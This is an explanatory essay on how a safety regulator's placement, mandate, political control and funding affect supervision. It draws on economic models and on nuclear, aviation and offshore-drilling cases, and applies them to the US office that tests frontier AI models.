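# Where to Place a Safety Regulator: Promotion Mandates, Political Dependence and the Case of Frontier AI

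## What does it mean to place a safety regulator?

A safety regulator is a public body that checks whether the firms in an industry work safely and can usually make them fix faults. Such bodies oversee nuclear plants, airlines and banks. Placing a regulator means deciding where it sits, who can dismiss its head, what other duties it has and who pays for it. Whether placement affects how well a regulator works is an old question in banking and nuclear power. It has come up again with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

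In the United States, a small office in the Department of Commerce is responsible for testing frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it took a new name and the acronym CAISSI. The department says on its website that its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and calls itself the "voice of business in the Federal Government". The office's own duties include some of that mission. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, CAISI would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also be industry's main point of contact in government, and would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

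Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that some members of Congress considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Critics feared that CAISI's findings might now be changed or withheld to suit technology companies. Others thought that closeness to the President could give CAISI more standing and add to its small budget of $10 million a year.

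These two complaints need different remedies, though people tend to conflate them. Moving CAISI to the Department of Energy would take it out of a department with a growth mission, but it would not reduce its dependence on the White House, since the President also appoints the Secretary of Energy.

### The four parts of placement

An agency's mandate is the set of duties that a law or a minister gives it. A promotion mandate is a duty to help an industry grow, compete or attract investment. A dual-mandate agency has a promotion mandate and must also supervise the same industry for safety. CAISI nearly fits this definition, though its safety work relies on voluntary agreements with the developers.

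Position is the agency's place on the organisation chart: inside a ministry (and which one matters), or outside them all.

Control is the power of elected politicians and their appointees to steer the agency's leadership and rules. They may appoint and dismiss its head, hold up its rules or give it direct orders. US agencies inside departments, for example, must send draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President. Political dependence refers to these powers together with power over the agency's budget.

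The last part of placing a regulator is deciding how to fund it. An appropriation is money that the legislature votes, usually each year, while a levy is a compulsory charge on the supervised firms. Who pays is a separate question from who sets the amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, collects fees to fund its budget, but Congress decides how much it may spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023). Most of the other federal financial regulators set their own budgets.

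This division differs a little from the usual one in the literature on banks. *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability* (Taylor and Quintyn, 2002), an International Monetary Fund working paper, divides independence into regulatory, supervisory, institutional and budgetary kinds. A shorter version, *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (Quintyn and Taylor, 2004), explains each kind. An agency has regulatory independence if it can set technical rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold, without going through a long political process. It has supervisory independence if it can inspect, punish and license firms without interference. Institutional independence means secure tenure for senior staff, a commission of experts at the top and open decision-making. Budgetary independence means the agency can staff itself as it sees fit.

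All four concern freedom from outside pressure rather than what the agency is for, so an agency could score well on every one and still have a duty to promote the banks it examines. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on the design of regulators, separates an agency's "vertical" structure, its relation to the politicians above it, from its "horizontal" structure, the range of its tasks. Mandate belongs to the horizontal structure, and position, control and money belong to the vertical.

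A regulator's mandate and its political dependence can vary independently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards to save lives and cut the cost of accidents. It has no duty to promote car sales. But it is politically dependent, because it belongs to the Department of Transportation, and the President chooses its administrator and can dismiss that person at will. Conversely, the old US Atomic Energy Commission stood outside every department but had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

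An agency's place in the government's structure is a poor guide to how much the President controls it. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which is inside the Department of Energy, has long had considerable freedom from the President, while the Small Business Administration, which is outside the departments, generally follows the President's policies. Since then the Supreme Court has increased the President's control over many agencies without changing where they sit. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Members of dozens of similar commissions can now probably be dismissed in the same way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve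 is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection from such dismissal on the same day.

A regulator's placement is also distinct from its power. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first of the American independent commissions, to regulate the railways. It put the commission in the Department of the Interior, whose secretary had to approve many of its administrative affairs. Congress moved it out two years later, but the commission remained fairly weak until a 1906 law greatly enlarged its powers. CAISI is weak in a similar way, because no law obliges a developer or another agency to act on what its testers find, and moving it would not change that.

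An agency's legal independence, which is its freedom from political direction as written in law, can differ from its actual independence, which is the freedom it has in practice. Carrigan and Poole report that in developing countries, how often central bank governors lose their jobs is a better sign of independence than anything in the bank's statute. They add that an agency with few legal protections may still work undisturbed if overruling it would require the agreement of a president, a legislature and the courts. They also cite a study of American agencies that found no single feature common to all those that lawyers call independent, and argued for dropping the word. The word is still useful if one treats independence as a matter of degree.

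### Five institutional forms

Governments have combined the four parts in many ways, but most arrangements resemble one of the forms in the table below, listed from least to most separate from ministers.

| Form | Who stands over it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit in an economic ministry | A minister responsible for growth | CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology at Commerce |
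| Unit in another ministry | A minister with a different main task | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, at Transportation |
| Agency with its own head | The president or the legislature, with no minister between | Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the big US mortgage companies |
| Multi-member commission | The same, but several people share the decisions | SEC |
| Industry-funded body under public oversight | A public regulator that can reject its rules | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers under the SEC |

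The last of these is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a public agency.

Having a commission instead of a single head mainly slows a president's efforts to change an agency. A president can change a single-headed agency by replacing its director, but a board with fixed terms takes longer to turn over. US financial regulators have boards of three, five or seven members, according to a chart in Brookings' *Who should regulate: chairs or majorities of the board?*, and the law requires some balance between the parties on all of them except the Federal Reserve. Quintyn and Taylor preferred commissions for bank supervisors. After *Slaughter*, members of American commissions have much less protection from removal, though a president who removes them may leave too few to act where the law requires a quorum.

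The order is rough. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, a core economic ministry. But it has its own head, sets its own budget and is funded by fees from the banks. Judged only by how independent its funding is, it would rank well above the SEC.

A more serious limitation is that the table measures only distance from ministers. A body far from ministers can still be close to the industry, and the industry-funded body is the closest of the five to the firms it polices. A regulator is captured when it is steered towards the interests of the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that agencies tend to respond to whichever interest group is best organised, and Quintyn and Taylor accept that the risk of capture grows when politicians give up control. But Carrigan and Poole point out that an industry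 may capture the politicians, in which case distance from them protects the regulator. Which danger is greater probably depends on the country and the industry, and no ranking of forms can settle it in advance.

### Regulation, supervision and what counts as doing it badly

Regulation, in the narrow sense, means writing general rules, while supervision means examining individual firms and correcting their faults. A rule might require every bank to hold a certain amount of capital. A supervisor reads one bank's loan files, decides that a tenth of the loans will never be repaid, and tells the directors to raise more capital. Bank supervisors study banks' figures remotely and inspect the banks on site. They watch a weak bank more closely, and they can withdraw its licence or, in extreme cases, take the bank away from its owners.

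Placement may matter more for supervision than for rule-writing, because much of supervision happens out of sight. An American agency that wants to change a rule must usually publish a draft and answer the comments it receives, so anyone who pressures the agency risks leaving a trace. A phone call asking an examiner to give one bank another six months leaves much less of a trace. Quintyn and Taylor make this point about interference by both politicians and the industry, and it is why they call supervisory independence hard to establish and guarantee. CAISI does the examining part of supervision but cannot do the correcting part, so by this definition it is not yet a supervisor.

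The claim that badly placed agencies supervise less well could mean several things. A supervisor can miss a fault that a competent examiner would have found. It can know that a firm is unsound and choose not to act, or to act late, which is called forbearance. It can rate a firm more favourably than its condition warrants. More of the firms it supervises can fail, or fail at greater public cost. It can also be too strict, delaying sound firms and imposing costs that make nobody safer. A study that counts only disasters can miss this last kind of error, because a nuclear regulator that refused every licence would have a perfect accident record.

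None of these is simple to measure. To show that action came late, a researcher has to know when the supervisor learned of the problem. To show that a grade was lenient, the researcher needs a second opinion on the same firm. Failures are visible, but they depend on the economy and luck as well as on the supervisor. Many studies of banks therefore measure a bank's weakness by its non-performing loans, those whose borrowers have stopped paying on schedule. This measure can mislead too, because a strict examiner who makes a bank admit to its bad loans will raise the reported share for a while. Counts of activity can also mislead. Carrigan and Poole cite research in which European competition authorities investigated and punished more cases the more independent they were. This is good evidence that independence changes what agencies do, but weaker evidence that markets became more competitive.

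### Why most of the measurements come from banks

Carrigan and Poole found little evidence on regulatory outcomes, mostly because people cannot agree on which outcomes to count. Research on central banks is richer because anyone can look up the inflation rate. Evidence on bank supervision falls somewhere between these two cases. Researchers can compare many bank supervisors, even within one country. The Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom?* notes that critics call the American system fragmented, with overlapping federal regulators and another set in the states. A state agency and a federal one may examine the same bank in turn, under the same rules, and each gives it a numerical rating that stays on file. A test of leniency needs a second opinion on the same bank, and these ratings come close to providing one.

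Banks also fail fairly often. Several hundred failed in the United States in the years after 2008, enough for statistical analysis, whereas nuclear power has had a handful of major accidents in its history. Because banks keep similar accounts across much of the world, researchers can also compare countries. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, matched reforms in 43 countries to data on individual banks.

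Frontier AI has few firms, changes fast and lacks any settled measure of safety. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American developer, five companies in all, had joined CAISI's voluntary testing.

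## Why might promotion duties or political control weaken supervision?

A supervisor with a promotion mandate uses the same staff to promote an industry and to supervise it. Outsiders can see the results of promotion, such as a minister opening a new reactor or announcing an investment, more easily than those of supervision, because nobody can identify the accidents that inspectors prevented. Economists have a standard model of this problem, and a different one of what happens when politicians can overrule a supervisor.

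### Two jobs and one staff

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but cannot watch the work. The employer has only an imprecise measure of the results, and no measure for some tasks. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. More effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for the worker, so a bonus makes the worker try harder but also shifts effort towards the task that earns it.

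Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known illustration is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract may contain no bonus. If a house builder's attention to detail is essential and nobody can measure it, the owner should not pay extra for finishing on time, even though the date is easy to check. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks if no task pays better than another.

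Few officials earn bonuses, so the model needs adapting for a government agency. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that officials work mainly for their reputations, which bring them promotion, re-election or a job in industry. Reputation works like a bonus for whatever outsiders watch. If nobody expects an official to try hard at a task, outsiders learn nothing about the official's talent from a poor result. The official then has little reason to try, which confirms the low expectation.

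An official with two tasks may focus on one or divide effort between them, depending on what counts as proof of ability. If a weak official would fail at both tasks regardless of effort, one success is enough to prove ability, so an able official does best to put all effort into a single task. If only success at both would prove ability, splitting the effort can make sense.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, applied this reasoning to government agencies and found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives. They weaken further if outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing because, according to Tirole's earlier paper, people who do not know what an official was trying to do give the official only part of the credit for a good result or the blame for a bad one.

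In these models, officials neglect whichever task outsiders are not watching, and that task is not always safety. Outsiders watch safety very closely for a year or two after a disaster, so the models give reason to expect weak supervision mainly in quiet times, when the news covers growth rather than accidents.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff-days to divide between inspecting a plant and promoting the industry. With no inspection, the plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 100. With 100 days of inspection, the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss to 20. If every day of inspection helps equally, each one reduces the expected loss by 0.8. A day of promotion is worth 0.5 to the public, so the agency should spend all its time inspecting.

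Now suppose that the agency's head gets full credit for promotion but counts only a fifth of accident losses, perhaps because an accident would probably happen after the head had left. To the head, a day of inspection is worth 0.16 and a day of promotion is worth 0.5, so the agency spends its time on promotion. An agency whose only duty is safety gets no credit for promotion, so it spends its time on inspection.

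If the accident risks are halved, to 5% without inspection and 1% with it, promotion becomes the better choice for the public. A day of inspection now reduces the expected accident loss by only 0.4, which is less than the public would gain from promotion. The safety-only agency still inspects, because it gives promotion no weight. For each case, the table shows the public's net benefit, which is the benefit of promotion minus the expected accident loss.

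| Chance of an accident | 100 days of inspection | 100 days of promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% without inspection, 2% with it | −20 | −50 |
| 5% without inspection, 1% with it | −10 | 0 |

The agency that promotes and the safety-only agency each act the same way whatever the risk. The public loses 30 under the first when the plant is dangerous, and 10 under the second when the plant is fairly safe. Critics of nuclear licensing complain of the second problem, over-caution.

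An agency head with both duties who counted accident losses in full would choose correctly in both cases. In the more dangerous case, counting more than 62.5% of the losses would be enough. The harm comes from undercounting accidents while a promotion mandate offers a better-rewarded use of the staff, so having two duties is not harmful in itself.

The all-or-nothing choices come from assuming that every day of inspection helps equally. In practice the first few days probably catch the worst faults. Suppose that in the dangerous plant the saving falls steadily from 1.6 on the first day to nothing on the hundredth, so that the total is still 80. The public then does best with about 69 days of inspection. A head who counts half of accident losses chooses about 38, and a safety-only agency uses all 100.

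Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strongly to reward the visible task when the worker does some of both. Without an adjustment for risk, the best reward is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the value of a little more of the visible task, B₂ is the value of a little more of the hidden one, and k is the amount of the hidden task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the visible one. If a day of promotion takes a full day from inspection, k is 1. In the dangerous case, the best reward for promotion is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the legislature should discourage promotion even though it is useful. With the lower risks, the best reward is 0.1.

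If the promoters had their own staff and budget, promotion would take almost nothing from inspection, so k would be close to zero and the legislature could reward promotion at nearly its full value. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about job design. They find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. For a regulator, this could mean two agencies, or two divisions of one agency if nobody at the top can move staff between them.

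They also find that an employer should restrict side activities, such as private business in working hours, most when the main job is hard to measure. The employer may be right to forbid even a quite valuable activity if it takes too much of the worker's time. A law that bars a safety regulator from promoting its industry follows the same logic, so people can defend the law and still think promotion has value.

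### Elections and delay

The usual economic argument against political control is that plans can be time-inconsistent, meaning that the people who made a plan will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, but people build anyway because they foresee that protecting the houses will be worth the money once they are there.

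The idea had most influence on central banking. Politicians facing re-election may accept higher inflation later for a stronger economy now. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2026) recount that central bank independence emerged in the late 1980s as a remedy, with unelected officials taking over monetary policy. Taylor and Quintyn argued in 2002 that bank supervisors need independence for the same reasons. Closing a bank is unpopular, and a politician who wants to avoid it can press the supervisor to arrange a rescue or excuse the bank from the rules, even if this will cost more in the end.

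Suppose that closing a failing bank costs 10 now or 15 after the next election, and that a politician counts any later cost at half. Waiting seems to cost 7.5, so the politician waits. A few years earlier, when both dates were in the future, the same politician would have counted the costs as 5 and 7.5 and might have voted for a law requiring prompt closure. After the election, the delay can repeat. If waiting again would raise the cost from 15 to 22.5, the politician counts the later cost as 11.25 and waits again. A supervisor who counts later costs in full, and whom the politician cannot overrule, closes the bank now, at a cost of 10.

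Delay alone does not prove interference. If the bank has an even chance of recovering by the election, and closing it would cost 15 if it does not recover, the expected cost of waiting is 7.5, and even a wholly independent supervisor would wait. A researcher who sees only that the bank stayed open cannot tell whether interference caused the delay without knowing what the supervisor believed about the bank.

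Independence does not remove every kind of time inconsistency. Kahn and Santos (2015), in *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, modelled regulators who cannot bind themselves in advance and who hold off closing banks in a crisis because closures then would harm society. Even if the supervisor is independent and well-meaning, and sparing the bank is the better choice at the time, bankers who expect to be spared have less reason to be careful.

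One solution is to give the decision to a body with narrower goals. Tirole describes a state-owned firm whose project has gone over budget. The money already spent cannot be recovered, so a government that weighs all the costs and benefits will often pay to finish the project, and the firm's managers know this. If overspending automatically passes control to a finance ministry that cares mainly about the budget, the threat to stop the project becomes credible. A supervisor whose only duty is safety could make credible threats for the same reason, although its narrow focus also makes it overcautious in the worked example.

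Politicians also interfere for reasons that have little to do with election timing. According to Quintyn and Taylor, supervisors in Indonesia were reluctant to act against banks with strong political connections, especially those linked to President Suharto's family.

The comparison between supervisors and central banks is imperfect. Quintyn and Taylor accept that a supervisor who withdraws a bank's licence uses the state's coercive power against private citizens, which a central bank does not do when conducting monetary policy. They take this as a reason for strong accountability, but still favour independence. *Four Decades of Time- (and Intellectual) Inconsistency* disputes even the case for independent central banks, on the ground that it neglects where central banks came from and how they relate to a country's other institutions. If that criticism is right, the case for independent central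 banks cannot alone justify independence for supervisors.

Independence may also protect a bad regulator. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) found that an independent agency makes policy more stable from one government to the next, but also makes capture harder to deter. Tirole makes a related point that long-term commitments encourage firms to invest, because a later government cannot take back what an earlier one promised, but also prevent the later government from reversing favours to an industry.

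### The case for dividing the tasks

Another argument, separate from divided effort, concerns evidence. The usual reference is Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), and Tirole (1993) gives a simple version. Courts do not ask one impartial lawyer to argue both sides, and governments may have similar reasons to let one ministry speak for industry and another for the environment.

In a hypothetical case, a government can relax, tighten or keep a safety rule. An investigator can search for evidence for relaxing it, evidence for tightening it, or both. Each search reduces the investigator's payoff by 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The rule changes only if exactly one search succeeds, and it changes in the direction that evidence supports. The investigator receives 10 if the rule changes and nothing otherwise, because superiors can see the decision but cannot judge the quality of the search.

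A single search earns the investigator 6 on average, minus a cost of 1, which leaves 5. With two searches, the rule changes only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The investigator then earns 4.8 on average, minus a cost of 2, which leaves 2.8. The investigator therefore stops after one search, and nobody looks for evidence on the other side. Tirole shows that a lone investigator will never search in both directions if each search is more likely than not to succeed. Two advocates, each paid 10 only if their own side wins, would both search, because each wins 24% of the time and expects 2.4 minus a cost of 1, or 1.4.

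Advocates hide evidence that hurts their case. An existing rule may therefore stay in place because one side has buried its evidence and the other has found none. Tirole also assumes that someone impartial hears both sides and decides well. A safety regulator that can refuse a licence on its own authority is both an advocate and a judge, so the argument fits better where a promoter and a safety body both report to a third party. In most governments that third party is a politician, which makes this case for separating the tasks hard to reconcile with the case for independence, which tries to keep politicians out.

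Dividing supervision among several agencies may also make capture harder. In Tirole's account, an official can help a firm by withholding information that the legislature lacks. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting regulatory tasks among several regulators can limit such collusion. Roughly, if one agency reads a firm's accounts and another inspects its plant, neither can do the firm as large a favour as a single agency that did both. The result assumes that regulators are self-interested, since honest ones would not collude. It also concerns dividing the work of supervision, not separating supervision from promotion, so an agency with no promotion mandate could still hold too many supervisory tasks.

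*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) considers monitoring before an accident and investigation after one in dangerous industries. It finds that giving these tasks to different bodies makes an investigation more likely and helps to prevent capture. Even without collusion, an agency that passed a plant as safe has some interest in not finding out why it later exploded, which is a simpler reason to separate the two tasks.

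### The case for keeping them together

The best argument for a combined agency is that somebody has to weigh safety against growth, and splitting the agency only moves that decision elsewhere. In the worked example, a body that gave everything full weight made the right choice at both levels of risk, which neither lopsided agency did. Two separate agencies could reach the same result only if something above them made them compromise.

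Lee (2016), in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, makes the wider case against giving each agency a single narrow purpose. Lee accepts that a narrow agency can motivate its staff and build expertise more easily, and does not have to balance competing aims. But Congress has many overlapping problems to assign. If agencies attend only to their core missions, other duties go undone, and these gaps can lead to a crisis. If Congress creates a new agency for each purpose, the agencies must spend time coordinating and may duplicate each other's work.

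In the basic model of Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), a firm with two regulators keeps less of the profit it makes from its private information than a firm with one, but it also produces less efficiently. Martimort explains the existence of multiple regulators by governments' limited ability to commit themselves, which suggests that the case for separating regulators is strongest where governments are least able to do so.

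The other reason to combine supervision with other duties is that it gives the agency information it needs. Bank supervision is a close parallel, because many countries place it inside the central bank. A central bank lends to banks in an emergency and needs to know whether a bank that asks for money is sound. But Quintyn and Taylor warn that a central bank that also supervises may keep interest rates too low in order to help weak banks, and that a bank failure could damage its reputation for controlling inflation. They call the arguments finely balanced, though the balance favours combination in developing countries, because the central bank there is often the most independent and best-staffed body available.

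Lee also discusses arrangements between the two extremes, such as giving a division autonomy inside a larger agency, setting deadlines for work the agency might neglect, and publishing a measure of its performance on that work. Pressure from other agencies can help too. In the multitask model, a protected inspection budget lowers k, while a good measure of safety work makes the hidden task easier to observe. These arrangements are cheaper than a new agency, but a minister or agency head who dislikes the results may find them easier to undo.

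### Supervisors who protect their own record

A supervisor may hide failures even without a promotion mandate or political pressure. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor argued this in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), a paper that Taylor and Quintyn cite. The public cannot directly observe how good a supervisor is, and may take a bank's closure as a sign of poor supervision. A supervisor that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to keep a weak bank open in the hope that it recovers.

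Suppose again that closing a bank costs the public 10 now. If the supervisor waits, there is a 20% chance that the bank recovers and costs nothing, and an 80% chance that it fails and costs 15. The expected cost of waiting is 12, so the supervisor should close the bank now. But suppose the supervisor also counts any visible failure, including a closure, as a loss of 20 to its own standing. Closing the bank now then means a certain loss of 30. Waiting carries an 80% chance of losing 35, an average loss of 28, so the supervisor waits.

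A supervisor sometimes has a public-interest reason to protect its reputation. If closing one bank persuades depositors that the supervisor is incompetent, they may withdraw money from sound banks that it also examined. Keeping quiet about one bad bank could then prevent a panic, although outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the supervisor's real reason.

Japan in the 1990s seems to show that supervisors may let weak banks continue even without political orders to do so. Quintyn and Taylor think there was probably little direct political pressure on the finance ministry to allow this. They blame a lack of transparency and a widespread belief that the government stood behind the banks' debts. The supervisors were part of the ministry, so the case does not show what independent supervisors would have done.

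Making a supervisor more independent would do little to weaken this motive, and might strengthen it if the agency came to rely on its reputation to protect it from politicians. Rules that require action when a bank's capital falls below a fixed level would help more because they leave the supervisor less choice, but they would also close some banks that would have recovered.

### Telling the explanations apart

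These explanations all predict some weak supervision, but at different times and in different places.

| Cause of weak supervision | When it should be worst | What should reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition between tasks | Promotion brings visible rewards and there has been no recent accident | Removing the promotion duty, even if ministers keep their powers |
| Electoral delay | An election is close, whatever the agency's other duties | Taking closures, appointments and budgets out of politicians' hands |
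| Political favours | The firm has friends in government, at any time of year | The same protections from politicians |
| Reluctance to close banks in a crisis | Many banks are weak at once, even under an independent supervisor | Rules, fixed in advance, on when a bank must close |
| Protection of a reputation | The officials in charge approved or examined the firm earlier | A new head, or an outside examiner with no record to defend |
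| Collusion with the firm | One body holds all the information about it | A second body with part of the work |

The opposite error, excessive caution, needs a separate test. If narrow agencies are too cautious, we would expect them to delay or refuse approvals even where the risk is low, and the resulting harm would include plants that were never built.

Comparing existing agencies is also risky because promotion duties and political dependence may often occur together. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole predict that agencies with several missions will receive less autonomy. If they are right, a poor record at a dual-mandate agency could be due to either its mandate or its political dependence. Similarly, Bank Underground's *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (2025) finds that banks with more independent supervisors have fewer bad loans, which is consistent with both electoral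 delay and political favours. Separating those two explanations would require data on the dates of individual decisions or the firms' political connections.

The most useful cases are reforms that changed only one thing. If an agency lost its promotion mandate but kept the same minister, and its inspections then became stricter, that would support the multitask explanation. If its staff and powers also grew that year, they could have caused the change instead.

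## How did agencies that both promoted and policed an industry perform?

Between 1974 and 2012, the United States and Japan ended, or tried to end, the role of four safety regulators in promoting the industries they policed. The four were the US Atomic Energy Commission, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency and the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. In each case, critics said that helping the industry had made the agency lenient. Each reform changed more than the promotion mandate.

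### Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging these companies and licensing their plants. In 1961 the commission separated the two jobs by putting its licensing staff under a director of regulation, but the director reported to the same five commissioners who oversaw promotion.

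No disaster forced Congress to act. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation on American regulators, reports that critics alleged throughout the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. Some of the most damaging evidence came from the commission's own hearings on the systems that flood an overheating reactor with water, which began in 1972. Engineers from laboratories it funded testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules. The dispute was about how cautious the rules should be, and it is hard to tell from it whether a separate regulator would have made reactors safer.

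In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress declared that licensing should be separate from the Atomic Energy Commission's other work. It gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development to an Energy Research and Development Administration. Congress also split the Atomic Energy Commission to promote energy more effectively, because after the oil embargo of 1973 the government wanted a single agency to develop energy of all kinds.

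Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was a dedicated safety regulator, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its electricity, and three reactors melted down.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency showed forbearance by not making the company fix this.

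The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. It also blamed the regulators' ignorance, because they knew less than the company about its plants and came to depend on it. A promotion mandate does not explain that weakness, and removing one would not cure it. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body in the Prime Minister's Cabinet Office, outside the industry ministry, was also at fault. In 1993 it had decided that operators need not plan for a long loss of all power, and had asked the operators to write the justification.

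In August 2011 the government planned to merge the two bodies into a new agency under the Environment Ministry. The law parliament passed in June 2012 went further, creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the Environment Ministry, whose members the Prime Minister appoints with parliament's consent. Parliament also toughened the safety rules and applied them to existing plants. Any improvement in Japanese supervision since then could be due to the change of ministry, the switch to a commission or the tougher rules.

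### Aviation before and after 1996

A 1958 law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started in the cargo hold among old oxygen generators, which a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps.

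In 1997 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, blamed the ValuJet crash on the airline, its contractor and the FAA. After a 1988 fire on another aircraft, the board had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in cargo holds like the one on the ValuJet plane. The FAA had refused because it thought the cost outweighed the benefit. The board also found that the FAA had monitored ValuJet's maintenance poorly.

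The agency may have refused because it put airlines' profits first, but American agencies commonly weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, even when they have no duty to promote an industry. The poor monitoring fits the theory of competing tasks somewhat better, though an agency short of inspectors would also struggle to keep up with an airline growing that fast.

Congress changed the FAA's mandate in October 1996, before the board had finished its investigation. It made safety the highest priority and replaced the duty to encourage air commerce with a duty to encourage its safety, but it kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions.

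The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much this left unchanged. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down after the sensor gave a false reading.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees examine designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them and makes decisions about their careers. The conflict Congress had tried to remove from the agency in 1996 therefore also existed in the jobs of individual Boeing engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

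The House of Representatives' transportation committee published this figure in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It concluded that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers in other safety disputes. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a correction the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

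Congress was partly responsible for the delegation. It had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more and certify aircraft faster, and it passed another law to that effect three weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 it partly reversed course, requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf and forbidding manufacturers to interfere with them.

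The 737 MAX is good evidence against relying on a change in the wording of a regulator's mandate. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a regulator stops promoting an industry, because the FAA kept part of its old duty to promote aviation and the drafters of the 1996 change meant it to alter very little.

### Offshore drilling

In 1982 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) inside his department. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil.

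The presidential commission on the spill found many shortcomings in MMS's regulation. For example, MMS began discussing a standard for safety management (the procedures a company uses to control its own risks) with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standard was still voluntary when the rig exploded. The Interior Department's inspector general had reported in 2008 that some MMS employees took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with the companies' staff.

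A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split up MMS because its missions conflicted. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

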